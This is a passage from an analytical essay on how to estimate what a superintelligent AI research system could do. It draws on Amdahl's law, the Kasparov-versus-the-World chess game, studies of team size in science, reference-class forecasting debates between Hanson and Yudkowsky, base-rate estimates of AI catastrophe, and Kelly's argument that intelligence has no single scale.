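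The paper's estimate is already heavily discounted, since a ten-million-fold rise in effort yields an average pace of progress only about thirty times today's. Its model allows for discoveries becoming harder as the easy ones run out, and for researchers who work in parallel getting in each other's way, which economists call "stepping on toes". Any mistake in the paper is much less crude than assuming that discoveries increase in proportion to effort.

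The figures count additional researchers of the same quality. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a smaller number of smarter AIs would often achieve more than a larger number of that quality, and they treat this as a reason to think their growth rates are too low. They don't estimate how much more the smarter AIs would achieve. Their arithmetic therefore covers number and speed, which are familiar quantities, but leaves out differences in quality, which people find hard to judge.

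### Tasks that won't divide

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out how much faster a job gets when more processors share it. If workers can divide 95 percent of a task among themselves, and the other 5 percent has to happen in sequence, then *N* workers finish it faster by a factor of

1 / (0.05 + 0.95/*N*).

As *N* grows, the second term in the denominator approaches zero and the factor approaches 1/0.05, or 20. A project that would take one person twenty years will therefore take at least a year, even with 50 million people. The first thousand workers cut the time by a factor of 19.6, and the other 49,999,000 barely reduce it further.

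Faster thinkers can shorten some delays that more thinkers can't. If the last year is spent on an argument in which each step depends on the one before, faster minds will finish it sooner, but they won't shorten a year spent watching patients to see whether a drug is safe.

Amdahl's law assumes that the task stays the same size. John Gustafson, another computer scientist, pointed out in 1988 that people who get more processors usually take on a bigger problem. Fifty million chemists could split up and test tens of millions of compounds in the same year, and the total work done would be nearly proportional to their number. So 50 million workers can multiply output by 20 or by tens of millions, depending on whether the goal is to finish one thing sooner or to finish more things by the same date.

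### The best of a million

Other tasks depend on one person's having a very good idea. Here the size of a group matters mainly because a larger group is likely to include a better best member. Suppose ability at some task follows a normal distribution, the bell curve. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for how far above the average the best of *n* people should be, in standard deviations:

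(0.2069 × ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)<sup>4</sup>

The logarithm of a logarithm grows extremely slowly, so the best member hardly improves as the group grows.

| People | Speed-up on a task that is 95% divisible | Expected best, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.0 | 4.9 |
| 50,000,000 | 20.0 | 5.6 |

On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, the best of a thousand people would be at about 149, the best of a million at 173 and the best of 50 million at 184, although no test is reliable at such high scores. Raising everyone's ability is far more effective than enlarging the group. Raising every member of a group of a thousand by one standard deviation improves its best member as much as expanding the group to about 50,000.

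Research productivity may not follow a bell curve. Shockley found in his laboratory that the most productive researchers can produce ten times as much as the least productive. If each standard deviation of ability tripled the value of a person's work, the best researcher in a million would do work about six times as valuable as the best in a thousand, but the group would have to be a thousand times as large.

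Copies of an AI model also vary less than people do. They have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, so 50 million copies are not 50 million independent attempts at an idea. Suppose that nine tenths of the variance in the quality of attempts at a problem comes from factors all copies share, and only the last tenth differs from copy to copy. The expected best of 50 million is then about 1.8 standard deviations above average, the same as for 16 independent people. The average itself could still be far above any human's, but that would depend on the system's quality, which the number of copies doesn't measure.

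### Airliners and Go

Companies far outperform their individual members at some tasks but not at others. A single engineer at Boeing could not design an airliner nearly as good as the company's, because different people can work on the wings, engines, wiring and thousands of other parts. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* considers a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010. The company could have let its strongest player choose the moves, but it would not have played far above that player's level and would have lost to the world champion.

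They also mention a real contest, in which Garry Kasparov played chess against a team open to anyone in the world. Microsoft ran the game on its website from 21 June to 22 October 1999, with Kasparov playing White. The team had 24 hours to vote on each reply and normally played the move with the most votes, although Microsoft threw out one result near the end because of ballot stuffing. Four coaches, all strong players aged 14 to 19, each recommended a move. People could vote for one of these or for a move of their own, according to Microsoft's *World Chess Champion Garry Kasparov Makes First Move Against World Team* (1999).

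Microsoft (1999) counted more than 58,000 voters from over 75 countries by the end. After 62 moves, 51 percent of them voted to resign.

Far fewer people did the thinking. In *The Kasparov-World Match*, Marko and Haworth (1999) estimate that about 5,000 people took part in a typical vote. They estimate that 90 to 95 percent of voters saw only the coaches' suggestions, while a core of 10 to 20 people did most of the respected analysis on an online forum. One of the coaches, the 15-year-old American Irina Krush, collected the forum's best ideas and explained them to everyone else.

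The team lost partly because of how it made decisions. On move 51, an inferior move narrowly won the vote, and several people plausibly claimed to have voted for it many times. Microsoft denied that this was possible, and one participant then cast 5 percent of a later vote alone. Later analysis suggests that the team could still have drawn the game on move 54, but it chose a losing move. On move 58, an email failure kept Krush's recommendation off the site, and the voters picked a move that the forum's analysts knew would lose quickly.

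Nielsen's interpretation of the game in *Kasparov versus the World* is almost the opposite of Arbital's. He thinks the World team became stronger than any of its members, and perhaps stronger than any player in history except Kasparov at his best. Kasparov said he had spent more energy on this game than on any other, and often couldn't tell who was winning. Krush kept a public tree of possible moves and replies so that thousands of people didn't repeat one another's work. The team played her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

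A chess player named Steven, commenting on Nielsen's essay, was less surprised. With a day for each move, anyone can consult books and move pieces around on a board, which removes much of a champion's advantage. He thought three ordinary grandmasters analysing together at this pace would be favourites against Kasparov, and that the crowd did well because it followed a few experts.

One game can't settle this. Steven put Kasparov about 150 rating points above Alexander Khalifman, a strong grandmaster who was sending ideas to Krush. A team as good as Khalifman would expect to score about 30 percent against Kasparov, and a team as good as Kasparov 50 percent, so one loss hardly distinguishes them. Kasparov also had his own advisers and computers, and he could read the other side's discussions.

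Later games suggest that the size of the crowd matters little. Paul recounts in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, checkmated a crowd of about 70,000 in 2024. A year later Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked player, drew against a crowd of more than 143,000 with five coaches. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that this crowd came within 700 votes of giving away a piece on its fifth move. The 58,000 who played Kasparov came closer to a draw than the 70,000 who played Anand, and they seem to have been better organised.

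By 2020 the best chess program had a rating 676 points above the highest any human has reached, and its strength did not come from combining more players. A gap that large implies that the human would score about 2 percent of the points against it. No crowd has come close to that large an advantage over a champion.

### Team size in science

In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) examined more than 50 million teams and found that small ones tend to introduce new ideas while large ones develop existing ideas. The journal *Nature* published the study in 2019. If the finding is right, enlarging a research group changes the kind of work it does as well as the amount.

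It depends on a score that researchers calculate from later citations:

*D* = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

*F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of the works in its reference list, *B* is the number that cite both the paper and works in the list, and *R* is the number that cite only works in the list. A score near +1 means later scientists stopped citing the older work, so the paper was disruptive. A negative score means they usually cited the older work alongside the paper, so the paper built on that work.

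In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) argue that this score is unfair to large teams. Large teams list more references, and a longer list makes a later paper more likely to cite something on it. Huang and Xie deleted references at random until papers from teams of every size had lists of similar length, and the pattern reversed. They also devised a score that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. By that measure, disruption rose with team size in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s. Papers that won Nobel Prizes had 6.45 authors on average, while comparable papers had 2.22.

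The same month, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, defended the original result, which Wu had helped to produce. Their example is a 1995 paper that reported creating a Bose–Einstein condensate, a new state of matter, in sodium atoms. Another group had just done this in rubidium, so the paper extended a discovery. Its old score of −0.55 fits a paper that extends a discovery, but its new score is +0.61.

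The error arises because a paper can score below zero against a reference only if more than half of the later papers citing that paper also cite the reference. An obscure reference never has enough citations for this, and most reference lists contain many obscure works, which pull the average up. Lin and colleagues found 107 Nobel-winning papers that the old score classed as developmental, and the new score classed 106 of them as disruptive. Among papers with equally long reference lists, they still found that teams were more likely than single authors to produce strongly developmental work.

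The dispute is unresolved. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deleting references by itself raises a paper's score. They had to delete more from larger teams' papers, which may explain part of the reversal. But Lin and colleagues' test with equal reference lists covers only the most developmental 5 percent of papers, and large teams could produce more of those and also more of the most disruptive papers.

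These studies either put all teams above about ten people into one group or track team size only a little further. They also describe teams that formed because a problem seemed to need them. Experts with data on tens of millions of papers still disagree about whether ten authors are more original than one, so nobody should feel sure what 50 million authors would be like.

### Whether corporations already are superintelligences

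The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research thinks that people don't need to imagine a superintelligence, because they have lived with several for thousands of years. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a talk in which he gave corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples, since each has capabilities that individuals lack. He described how Japanese factories after the Second World War gave workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process, which helped them improve their own steps.

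If Weyl is right, there is a large reference class after all. People have centuries of experience of what companies and states can do and how they go wrong.

AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, accepts this view only in part. Companies come closest to Bostrom's collective superintelligence, although he reserved that term for groups much more powerful than any that exist. They can design every component of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But they aren't fast enough to write an operating system in a minute, however many people they employ, and they don't think better than their best members. The article suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably not have come up with Einstein's theory of general relativity.

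Arbital adds that an outsider can often see a better strategy than the one a company is following, and that companies often seem to plan worse than their chief executives. An AI could run copies that coordinate far better than employees do, or put all its computing power into one larger mind, which a company can't do by hiring more people.

A reader of the AISafety.info article objected that it treats a company as people working side by side, when a clever enough way of organising them might make many ordinary minds behave like one greater mind. Krush's analysis tree was a small step in that direction, and it got the World Team further than most people had expected. But the team was still trying to match one man, and nobody has shown an organisation of average physicists doing what Einstein did.

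Part of the disagreement is about what "superintelligence" means. If it means anything with abilities that no individual has alone, a string quartet is one. That use of the term is legitimate, but it doesn't help estimate what an AI would do in a year of research, because the AI might be "super" in ways that quartets and companies are not. Arbital warns that arguing from "corporations are superintelligences" can turn into reference class tennis, in which each side keeps offering the comparison that favours its conclusion. For example, someone who isn't worried about AI can cite companies, which people have learned to regulate, while someone who is worried can cite what people have done to chimpanzees.

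### Errors in both directions

Comparing an AI system to a group of elite thinkers can make it look weaker than it is. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, a page in the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any moment in August 2025. That is the population of a small nation, but the page puts little weight on the figure because a copy of an AI is unlikely ever to be much like a person. It argues that the hard part with computers is getting a machine to do something at all, and that doing it quickly and a million times over usually comes soon afterwards. On this argument, the size of Amodei's country is its least interesting feature, because anyone with enough chips can enlarge the population in minutes.

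This measure can also make a system look stronger than it is. Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, argues that a shortage of intelligence is not what holds economies back. Engineers still have to build a design, watch it fail and change it, and he doubts that any amount of intelligence can replace this with simulation. His best example is drinking water. Everyone knows what a good municipal water system looks like, but many poor cities still don't have one. Fifty million more engineers wouldn't change that, because residents don't want higher bills, unions fear for jobs, shopkeepers don't want the street dug up, and in some places armed gangs make money reselling water.

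The fifty million geniuses in Amodei's imagined country might be negotiators instead. He expects the country to divide its efforts among many fields, including relationship building and statecraft. Fukuyama says flatly that a machine could understand the obstacles but not overcome them, and the record of clever outsiders with plans for other people's cities supports his view. However, those outsiders were all human, so their record is weak evidence about a much better persuader.

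MacAskill and Moorhouse respond to the point about experiments by arguing that a century of progress is a total across all fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while drug trials stayed slow. In slow fields, abundant thinking could be used to choose better experiments, reuse old data and simulate what people now test by hand. To allow for delays, they also raise their estimate of the necessary growth in effort from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, which is still far below their conservative forecast.

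This is a good answer to whether the next decade will be turbulent. It is less help in predicting how many diseases the research system will cure in its first year, because the average gain across all fields can be enormous while the trial of a particular drug takes as long as ever. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower gains in drug development.

Their measure works best on jobs like predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, has done this for more than 200 million proteins, which they say would in some ways have taken millions of researcher-years by experiment. The conversion makes sense because the job consists of many similar tasks that a biologist can do, so twice as many biologists can work out the shapes of twice as many proteins.

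We can't express Einstein's contribution as a number of average physicists, because we don't know how many of them, working for how long, would have produced general relativity. The answer may be a hundred thousand, or no number may have been enough, and nobody has an experiment that could settle it. The same difficulty applies to the laureates in Amodei's "country of geniuses", because a system better than all of them may have ideas that can't be equated with the work of any particular number of laureates.

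## The view that past cases are a better guide than imagination

Counting laureates still requires someone to imagine what the laureates would do. People who hold the third view distrust that step, so they prefer to look up how earlier inventions, upheavals or predictions turned out and expect the next one to go much the same way. Planners can do this for a road because many earlier roads closely resemble it. For a machine far more capable than any person, the answer depends on which past cases count as similar, and people who favour this approach have reached very different answers.

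### Why detailed pictures mislead

Imagining a task in detail can make people more confident without making them faster or more accurate. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky (2010) describes an experiment in which one group planned where, when and how to do its Christmas shopping, and expected on average to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group only predicted a finishing date, on average four days before Christmas. Both groups finished three days before. In a similar study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before. When researchers asked about similar work in the past, the students said they had finished it one day before the deadline.

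Someone imagining the research system can easily make the same mistake. They might picture it reading every paper on ageing, noticing a neglected protein and designing a drug that works. Each added detail makes the story more convincing but less likely to come true. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, the economist Robin Hanson (2005) quotes a warning by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that people who think in scenarios find it "all too easy to mobilize support for far-out predictions". Their example is entrepreneurs, who often rate their chances well above the success rate of new businesses.

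People who hear such figures usually reply that their own case is different. Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo, whom Hanson also quotes, observed that people treat most important decisions as unique even when they could look up similar ones. Ignoring the special features of a case can even seem irresponsible. Hanson later gave the example of the internet boom of the 1990s, when investors believed the old rules no longer applied. The feeling that nothing like this has happened before is weak evidence, because people have it about ordinary projects too. But superintelligence is unprecedented by definition, so that claim doesn't rest only on a feeling.

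### The class of things said to resemble nothing

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in October 2005 on extropy-chat, a mailing list for people interested in future technology. Hanson opened the thread by asking whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation will come about instead of checking how long similar ones took. Yudkowsky answered that no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI. He thought an outside view needed cases that were close to independent draws from one distribution, like repeated rolls of the same die. He also thought that anyone who tried to put a number on the date was bound to fail.

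Hanson considered this far too strict. He proposed a reference class made up of events that someone predicted while saying that nothing existing was similar to them. Saying this about AI would put it in that class. Researchers could count how many of the predicted events happened and record how long each one took. Hanson thought this would give a useful estimate for a new event of that kind even if nobody knew anything else about it.

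Yudkowsky (2005), replying in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, objected that people can't make up a class and call the result an outside view. The class of curriculum projects was obvious to everyone in the Israeli team's case, but Hanson chose his class in the middle of an argument, when he already had a good idea of what he would find in it. Yudkowsky asked why he shouldn't use all predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in "N". There was also no ready-made list of Hanson's cases, so somebody would have to decide which ones counted, and a person who expected such predictions to fail would mostly remember failures.

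Hanson answered the same day that people can do statistics on any set of cases. He granted that leaving out cases because of their effect on the result would bias that result. But he thought predictions from the details of a case were so often bad that even a crude comparison with other cases was usually a big improvement. He pointed out that simple linear formulas often beat expert judgment, although the world isn't linear.

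The two men disagreed less about imagination than this suggests. A month later another member of the list, Hal Finney, recalled the thread and wrote that forecasting from scenarios was prone to many biases. Yudkowsky (2005) replied "Correct" in a thread on *The Proactionary Principle* and named one more. He accepted that imagination is unreliable but denied that a poor set of past cases would do better.

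People with no stake in the answer could meet much of the objection to Hanson's class by gathering the cases by a fixed rule, such as taking every prediction of an unprecedented event that one newspaper printed between 1900 and 1950. The cases would still only help estimate the chance that such an event happens and the typical delay before it does. They would not help estimate how much a superintelligence could do once it existed.

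### Rival classes and their answers

Later attempts show how much the choice of class matters. A LessWrong forum user called "taw" put belief in the Singularity, here meaning a sudden leap in machine intelligence, among "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil". By taw's count, none of those beliefs had come true, so taw put the chance that this one would at close to zero.

A record without successes doesn't justify an estimate of exactly zero, however. One standard rule adds half a success and half a failure to the record before calculating the rate:

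(successes + 0.5) / (cases + 1)

With 100 failed prophecies and no successes, this gives 0.5/101, or about 0.5 percent. With 1,000 it gives about 0.05 percent. The harder part is counting the cases. Farming and industry each brought about a new world, so the record contains successes if anyone foresaw either change. Taw's class also consists of beliefs, so it measures how reliable prophets are. The record of past prophecies is some evidence about a new one, but weaker evidence if people reached the new one in a different way.

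Hanson's preferred reference class is past events in which growth suddenly became much faster. He found four, which Yudkowsky lists with their dates and doubling times. The last column below divides each doubling time by the next.

| What was growing | Began | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains, in size | 550 million BC | 34 million years | |
| Human hunters, in number | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 148-fold |
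| Farmers, in number | 4700 BC | 860 years | 267-fold |
| Industrial economy | About 1730 | 58 years at first, about 15 now | 15-fold at first, 57-fold by now |

If AI sets off another such jump, the economy might double every few weeks or months. Yudkowsky gives Hanson's extrapolation as one to two weeks. Dividing today's doubling time of 15 years by the speed-ups in the table gives about three weeks, five weeks, three months or a year, depending on which earlier jump the next one resembles. The table also compares brain size, population and the economy, which have little in common except that each can double. Because Hanson's class contains only jumps that happened, it can't be used to estimate the chance of another.

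The economist Zach Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected many classes at once. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and the question was how likely a superhuman version would be to wipe out humanity or take over its resources. These are some of the estimates for extinction within fifty years:

| Class of past cases | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted average |
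|---|---|---|---|
| Known threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Incidents involving current AI systems | 0 | 0.104% | 0.07% |
| Serious defects in cars, drugs and other products | Almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.9% |
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |

The averages in the bottom and top rows differ by a factor of more than a thousand. The 67 percent comes from what happened to other species, such as the large animals that died out soon after humans reached their territory. Someone who compares AI with an asteroid strike can therefore disagree almost completely with someone who compares it with the arrival of human hunters, even though both cite data.

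Even within one row, the result depends on how people count inventions. No invention has ever killed everyone, so Freitas-Groff uses the rule that adds half a success and half a failure. The lowest figure for threatening inventions, 0.61 percent, comes from counting 81 separate inventions (0.5/82). The highest, 6.33 percent, corresponds to sorting them into about seven broad categories. Grouping the same history more coarsely makes extinction look about ten times as likely. Freitas-Groff also asks how high the true rate would have to be for a record with no extinctions to have less than a 1 percent chance. That rate is 5.53 percent for the 81 inventions but 48.7 percent for the seven categories, so having survived all seven rules out very little.

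Depending on how one combines the classes, the estimated chance of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and the share of humanity's present resources that AI would control ranges from 5 to 60 percent. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough, and it contains at least one error. The weighted average for AI's future share of the economy is given as 30.5 percent, which is below its lowest input, 34.3 percent. Correcting the averages would not remove the thousandfold gap between classes.

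None of these figures measures capability directly. The chance that an asteroid kills everyone has nothing to do with what a clever machine could invent, and a system could be extremely capable and do no harm. The figures for resources come closer, because taking control of resources requires some ability. Governments and companies control between 4.7 and 50 percent of resources, depending on the measure, which is some evidence of what a well-organised group can achieve. But the figures don't show how much of that control is due to the group's intelligence rather than its laws, size or age.

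### Whether any estimate escapes the problem

Philosophers knew this difficulty, called the reference class problem, long before anyone applied it to AI. Suppose a woman of 50 who smokes and runs marathons wants to know her chance of living to 80. The chance is 60 percent for women her age, 35 percent for smokers and 80 percent for marathon runners. All three figures are correct, and she belongs to all three groups. She could look at smokers who run marathons, but there may be too few of them to give a reliable figure. If she keeps narrowing the group by adding facts about herself, she will eventually be its only member, and nobody knows yet how long she will live.

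People often regard the reference class problem as a defect of frequentism, the theory that a probability is the proportion of cases in a class that turn out a certain way. The philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that rival theories have the same trouble in other forms. On the classical theory, for example, an event's probability is its share of the equally possible outcomes, so it depends on how someone divides up the outcomes. Hájek thinks the theories that avoid the problem do so by saying too little to be useful. If probability is only personal confidence, and a person's numbers only have to be consistent with one another, then the person needs no reference class but also has no reason to let those numbers guide their decisions.

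Doctors face the same question when they apply the results of a trial to one patient. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller proposed that they treat the probability as a degree of belief about that patient. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replied that this proposal misidentifies the problem and so doesn't solve it. A doctor who treats 35 percent as a degree of belief still needs a reason to choose 35 percent rather than 80.

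Hájek thinks the woman has no single true probability, because every probability is conditional on something. She has one chance given that she smokes and another given that she runs. He concedes that this leaves open which of these chances she should rely on. In the same way, there is one chance of upheaval given that AI is an invention and another given that it is like a new species, and there is no third chance "from the outside view" that settles which one to rely on.

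If an insurer's two models disagree about thousands of customers, it can wait a few years, see what happened to those customers, and correct whichever model was wrong. But a forecaster of superintelligence has only one case and can't wait for the result.

Reasoning from causes also depends on how things are classified. In his replies to Yudkowsky's essay, Hanson pointed out that an argument about a self-improving AI relies on categories such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". He argued that anyone who uses these categories should say what detail the categories leave out and how well people have predicted things with them before. By this standard, every informative estimate depends on treating some things as alike. The choice of class matters much less where all the plausible classes give similar answers, as they might for the cost of a road.

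### Reference class tennis

When the plausible classes disagree, the debate can turn into reference class tennis. Yudkowsky shows how easy this is to play by grouping self-improving AI with the origin of life and the point at which human design joined evolution as a way of making complicated things. People who had expected matters to continue roughly as before would have been badly wrong both times. The right class would be obvious only after the outcome, too late to help predict it. If AI improved suddenly, everyone could say it had been like the origin of life. If the whole economy sped up instead, they could say it had been like farming, and if nothing happened, like the prophecies in the Book of Daniel.

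In the comments, Hanson and Yudkowsky drew opposite lessons from the history of contact between peoples while debating whether it is safe to send signals to aliens. Hanson thought earlier meetings between peoples were the obvious comparison. Yudkowsky asked why he shouldn't plot how such meetings had become more peaceful as technology advanced, and extend the line to extremely peaceful aliens.

Yudkowsky's earlier essay *The Outside View's Domain* (2008) takes an example from Plato. Socrates argues that opposites come from each other, as waking comes from sleeping and sleeping from waking. Life and death are opposites, so the living must come from the dead, and souls must therefore exist in the underworld. Both pairs are called opposites, but what wakes a sleeper has no counterpart that revives the dead. Yudkowsky imagines that Socrates would have been much harder to answer if he could also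 have accused his critic of taking the inside view.

In his reply, *Parsing The Parable* (2008), Hanson took this to suggest that his growth jumps were no better than Plato's opposites. He maintained that inside and outside views are both valuable, and "typically of roughly comparable value". He later objected to the charge that he wanted to end the discussion, since he had spent more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than most people had. His objection is fair, and the charge fits taw better, because taw offered a success rate of zero as a reason to dismiss the idea without examining it.

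Freitas-Groff thinks the complaint about reference class tennis is informative but doesn't rule out using past cases. Some classes are more plausible than others, and a wide spread of answers at least shows what someone has to believe to reach a high or low estimate. A person who is very worried about AI is probably relying on what humans did to other animals. People can then argue about whether AI resembles a new species in the ways that mattered, which is more productive than comparing percentages. But this is also an argument about causes, which people had hoped to avoid by using past cases.

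Some of the trouble comes from the term "outside view" itself. The Effective Altruism Forum's article *Inside vs. outside view* records that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI, proposed in 2021 that people stop saying it altogether. He had noticed people using it to mean extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, averaging several models or simply feeling that an idea sounded like science fiction. The experiments on shopping and essays support a different method, which is asking how the same kind of task went last time. Kokotajlo wanted people to name the method they were using, so that nobody could use the good reputation of one, such as counting how many similar projects failed, to defend another, such as dismissing an idea because it sounds strange.

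### Combining several classes

If no reference class is clearly right, a forecaster can use several. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (Muehlhauser, 2013) compares this to choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city. Online reviews point to one place, a friend recommends another, and you know which cuisines you usually like. You weight each source by how well it has predicted your enjoyment before, and combine them.

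After that, you may adjust for something you know about the case. Muehlhauser imagines a diner who has just eaten a fruit containing a molecule that makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour. None of the reviews account for this, so the diner should expect to enjoy the meal less than they suggest. Muehlhauser also recommends saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that others exist.

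Weighting advice about restaurants is easy because the diner has eaten hundreds of meals and knows whose advice was good. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence, so the weights come from judgment. The result also depends on the method of averaging, and experts disagree about which to use. Freitas-Groff's averages for extinction include 0.005 percent from known threats, 3.9 percent from inventions and 6.7 percent from new species. With equal weights, the ordinary average of these three is about 3.5 percent, while the geometric average (the cube root of their product) is about 0.5 percent, because low figures pull it down much more. Combining kinds of past case is still better than choosing one arbitrarily, because it shows how uncertain the answer is. But deciding how similar AI is to each kind takes intuition.

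Muehlhauser thinks past cases work best when the same kinds of causes produced them, and that reasoning from details works best when people understand the causes and have few similar cases. The speed of computer chips illustrates the difference. The number of steps a processor could do one after another each second grew at a regular pace for decades, through several changes of technology. Someone relying on that record would have expected the growth to continue. But engineers were increasing the number of calculations faster than they were reducing the energy each one used, which meant chips would overheat by about 2005, and the trend broke in 2004.

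A later comment on Muehlhauser's article complicates this apparent victory for understanding the causes. A researcher who went back to the industry's own reports found warnings of a possible barrier between 2003 and 2005, but found nobody who had predicted that progress would stop there. The reports from 2001 to 2005 still set targets for chip speed far above what manufacturers achieved. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay *The Weak Inside View* (2008) argued that people who planned for computers to improve faster or slower than the long-term trend had usually done badly. Both accounts can be true, because following a trend works in most years and fails in the year it ends. Forecasting superintelligence resembles forecasting the year a trend ends.

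For problems that really are new, Yudkowsky recommends what he calls the weak inside view, which means thinking through the causes but drawing only loose conclusions, and only where the arguments point strongly one way. For example, this approach could support the conclusion that some AI will eventually improve itself very quickly, but not a date for when that will happen. Hanson thinks people should be most cautious about new theories where they know least, and should rely there on concepts that have already proved useful on familiar problems. Yudkowsky's advice guards against false precision, but Hanson's guards against elegant theories that nobody has been able to test, which are the greater danger when a few people have spent years developing them.

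### Testing a comparison: AI and electricity

Some comparisons are still better than others, and the arguments above suggest ways to tell which. People often say that AI is like electricity, meaning it will change every industry but take decades to do so. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors did not supply most of the power in American factories until about 1920.

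A useful reference class shares causes with the new case, not just a label such as "general-purpose technology". Electricity spread slowly partly because factory owners had built around a central steam engine, with shafts and belts to every machine, and gained little from motors until they rearranged the building. Companies that adopt AI also have to reorganise their work, so the causes are similar in that respect. The two technologies are much less similar in what they can do. Generators and motors couldn't design better versions of themselves or plan the new factories, whereas AI systems already do some of the work of improving AI.

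People should also choose the reference class before they know what forecast it leads to. Most people who mention electricity already know that it was slow, beneficial and manageable, and someone who wanted a frightening comparison would have picked nuclear weapons. Freitas-Groff estimates the chance that a major invention is transformative at between 1.25 and 17.8 percent, depending on which inventions count. Electricity was one of the successes, so anyone who chooses it assumes that AI will be one too, which may be reasonable but needs its own argument. It would be fairer to list every technology that experts of the time expected to change the whole economy, and only then look up how long each one took.

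The number of cases also matters. Electricity is one case, and steam engines and computers make three. Yudkowsky's standard is that the new case should differ from the old ones no more than they differ from one another. By that standard, a machine that can do research is an outlier among steam engines, motors and computers, so comparing it with them is an analogy. The lack of a better class doesn't make a poor one reliable. *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), a LessWrong post, criticises people who use a class that works badly because they couldn't find another, as if having a reference class were itself an argument that the prediction is correct.

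Finally, a forecaster should report the estimates from several reference classes. The history of electricity suggests that the main benefits take about forty years to arrive, while Hanson's growth jumps suggest an economy that doubles within weeks or months once the change is under way. Averaging the two would give a figure no one has reason to believe. The gap comes mostly from whether people must reorganise their work before a new capability is useful, or whether the new system can do the reorganising. Evidence on that question would be more useful than another comparison.

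The comparison with electricity helps with only one of the four judgments, the one about outcome, and only with how soon a capability produces benefits. It can't show whether one AI system is stronger than another, how far a superintelligence would surpass people, or what methods it would use.

Narrower questions can have much better reference classes. The lengths of thousands of past trials of similar drugs can help estimate how soon the research system could deliver a tested drug, because the pace of a patient's disease doesn't depend on who designed the treatment. A cleverer designer might shorten a trial by finding an early sign that the drug works, and Muehlhauser would adjust the estimate afterwards for this kind of detail. Past trials don't help estimate how many good drugs the system would think of.

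## The view that intelligence has no single scale and may have near limits

The three views so far all rest on the assumption that the research system would have far more of something than people have, and that the hard part is saying how much more. Some writers reject this. The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks minds differ in so many ways that there is no single scale on which one could be "far above human". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people are already close to the limit on some of the tasks that matter most. The physicist David Deutsch thinks another mind could be faster than ours or have a bigger memory, but could not have ideas that we are unable to understand. If these writers are right, people picture superintelligence badly partly because they overestimate how much there is to picture.

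### Minds that don't form a line

In a 2017 essay for *Backchannel* magazine, Kelly asks how anyone would rank an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla by intelligence. If intelligence were a single quantity, zoologists should be able to put these animals in order, and Kelly finds no evidence that they can. A squirrel remembers for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, though people outperform squirrels at nearly everything else. Kelly compares ranking minds from small animals up to geniuses with the old "ladder" of evolution, which runs from fish to reptiles to mammals to humans. Every living species has been evolving for equally long, so none is more evolved than another.

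He expects AIs to turn out like aeroplanes. Birds inspired the engineers, who ended up using fixed wings and propellers, which no animal has. An aeroplane is faster than a sparrow but can't land on a twig, so it is pointless to ask which flies better overall.

Some arithmetic shows how quickly the trouble grows. Suppose minds have ten separate abilities, and either of two minds is equally likely to lead on each. The chance that one of them leads on all ten is

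2 × (1/2)<sup>10</sup> = 1/512.

In the other 511 cases out of 512, which is more intelligent depends on how much weight each ability gets. But real abilities are correlated. Psychologists have known since Charles Spearman's work in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, so an all-round lead is much more common than 1 in 512.

A system can also be ahead of people without any common scale. If it is better than people at all ten abilities, it ranks higher however the abilities are weighted, but the size of its lead still depends on the weights. If a system got ten times as much done as the best people in mathematics and 5 percent more in diplomacy, a mathematician and a foreign minister would both be right to report very different gaps.

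Kelly doubts that any system will be best at everything, because every design involves trade-offs. A Swiss army knife does many jobs, but none of them very well. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines beat people at each physical task, but no single machine beats an average person at all of them. But his argument shows that a general tool will lose to specialised tools, and the research system would only have to beat people, whose minds are also general tools. It could use specialised programs where it was weak, as people use calculators.

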